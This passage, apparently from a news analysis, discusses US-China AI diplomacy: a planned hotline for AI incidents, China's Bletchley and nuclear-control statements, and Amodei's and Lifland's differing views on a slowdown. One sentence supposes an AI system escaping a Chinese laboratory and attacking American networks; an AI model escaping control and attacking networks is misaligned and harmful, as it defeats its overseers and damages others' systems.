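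The United States reached one small agreement with China in September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit and the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. A secure line between senior officials is also an early step in MIRI's sketch of how the two countries might build up to a treaty. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American networks, officials could use the line to explain that it was an accident and ask for help, but not to order the laboratory to shut down.

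Much less is known about whether China would join a slowdown. In 2023 its government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements and the hotline suggest that Chinese leaders take some of the dangers seriously, but none of them commits China to slowing its own companies. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone there was having second thoughts like those of the American executives.

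Amodei takes China's silence as a reason to slow down by no more than the American lead and to keep advanced chips out of China, while Lifland takes it as a reason to pause first and then negotiate to find out what China would accept. American export controls and Trump's refusal to slow down give Chinese leaders little reason to make the first offer.
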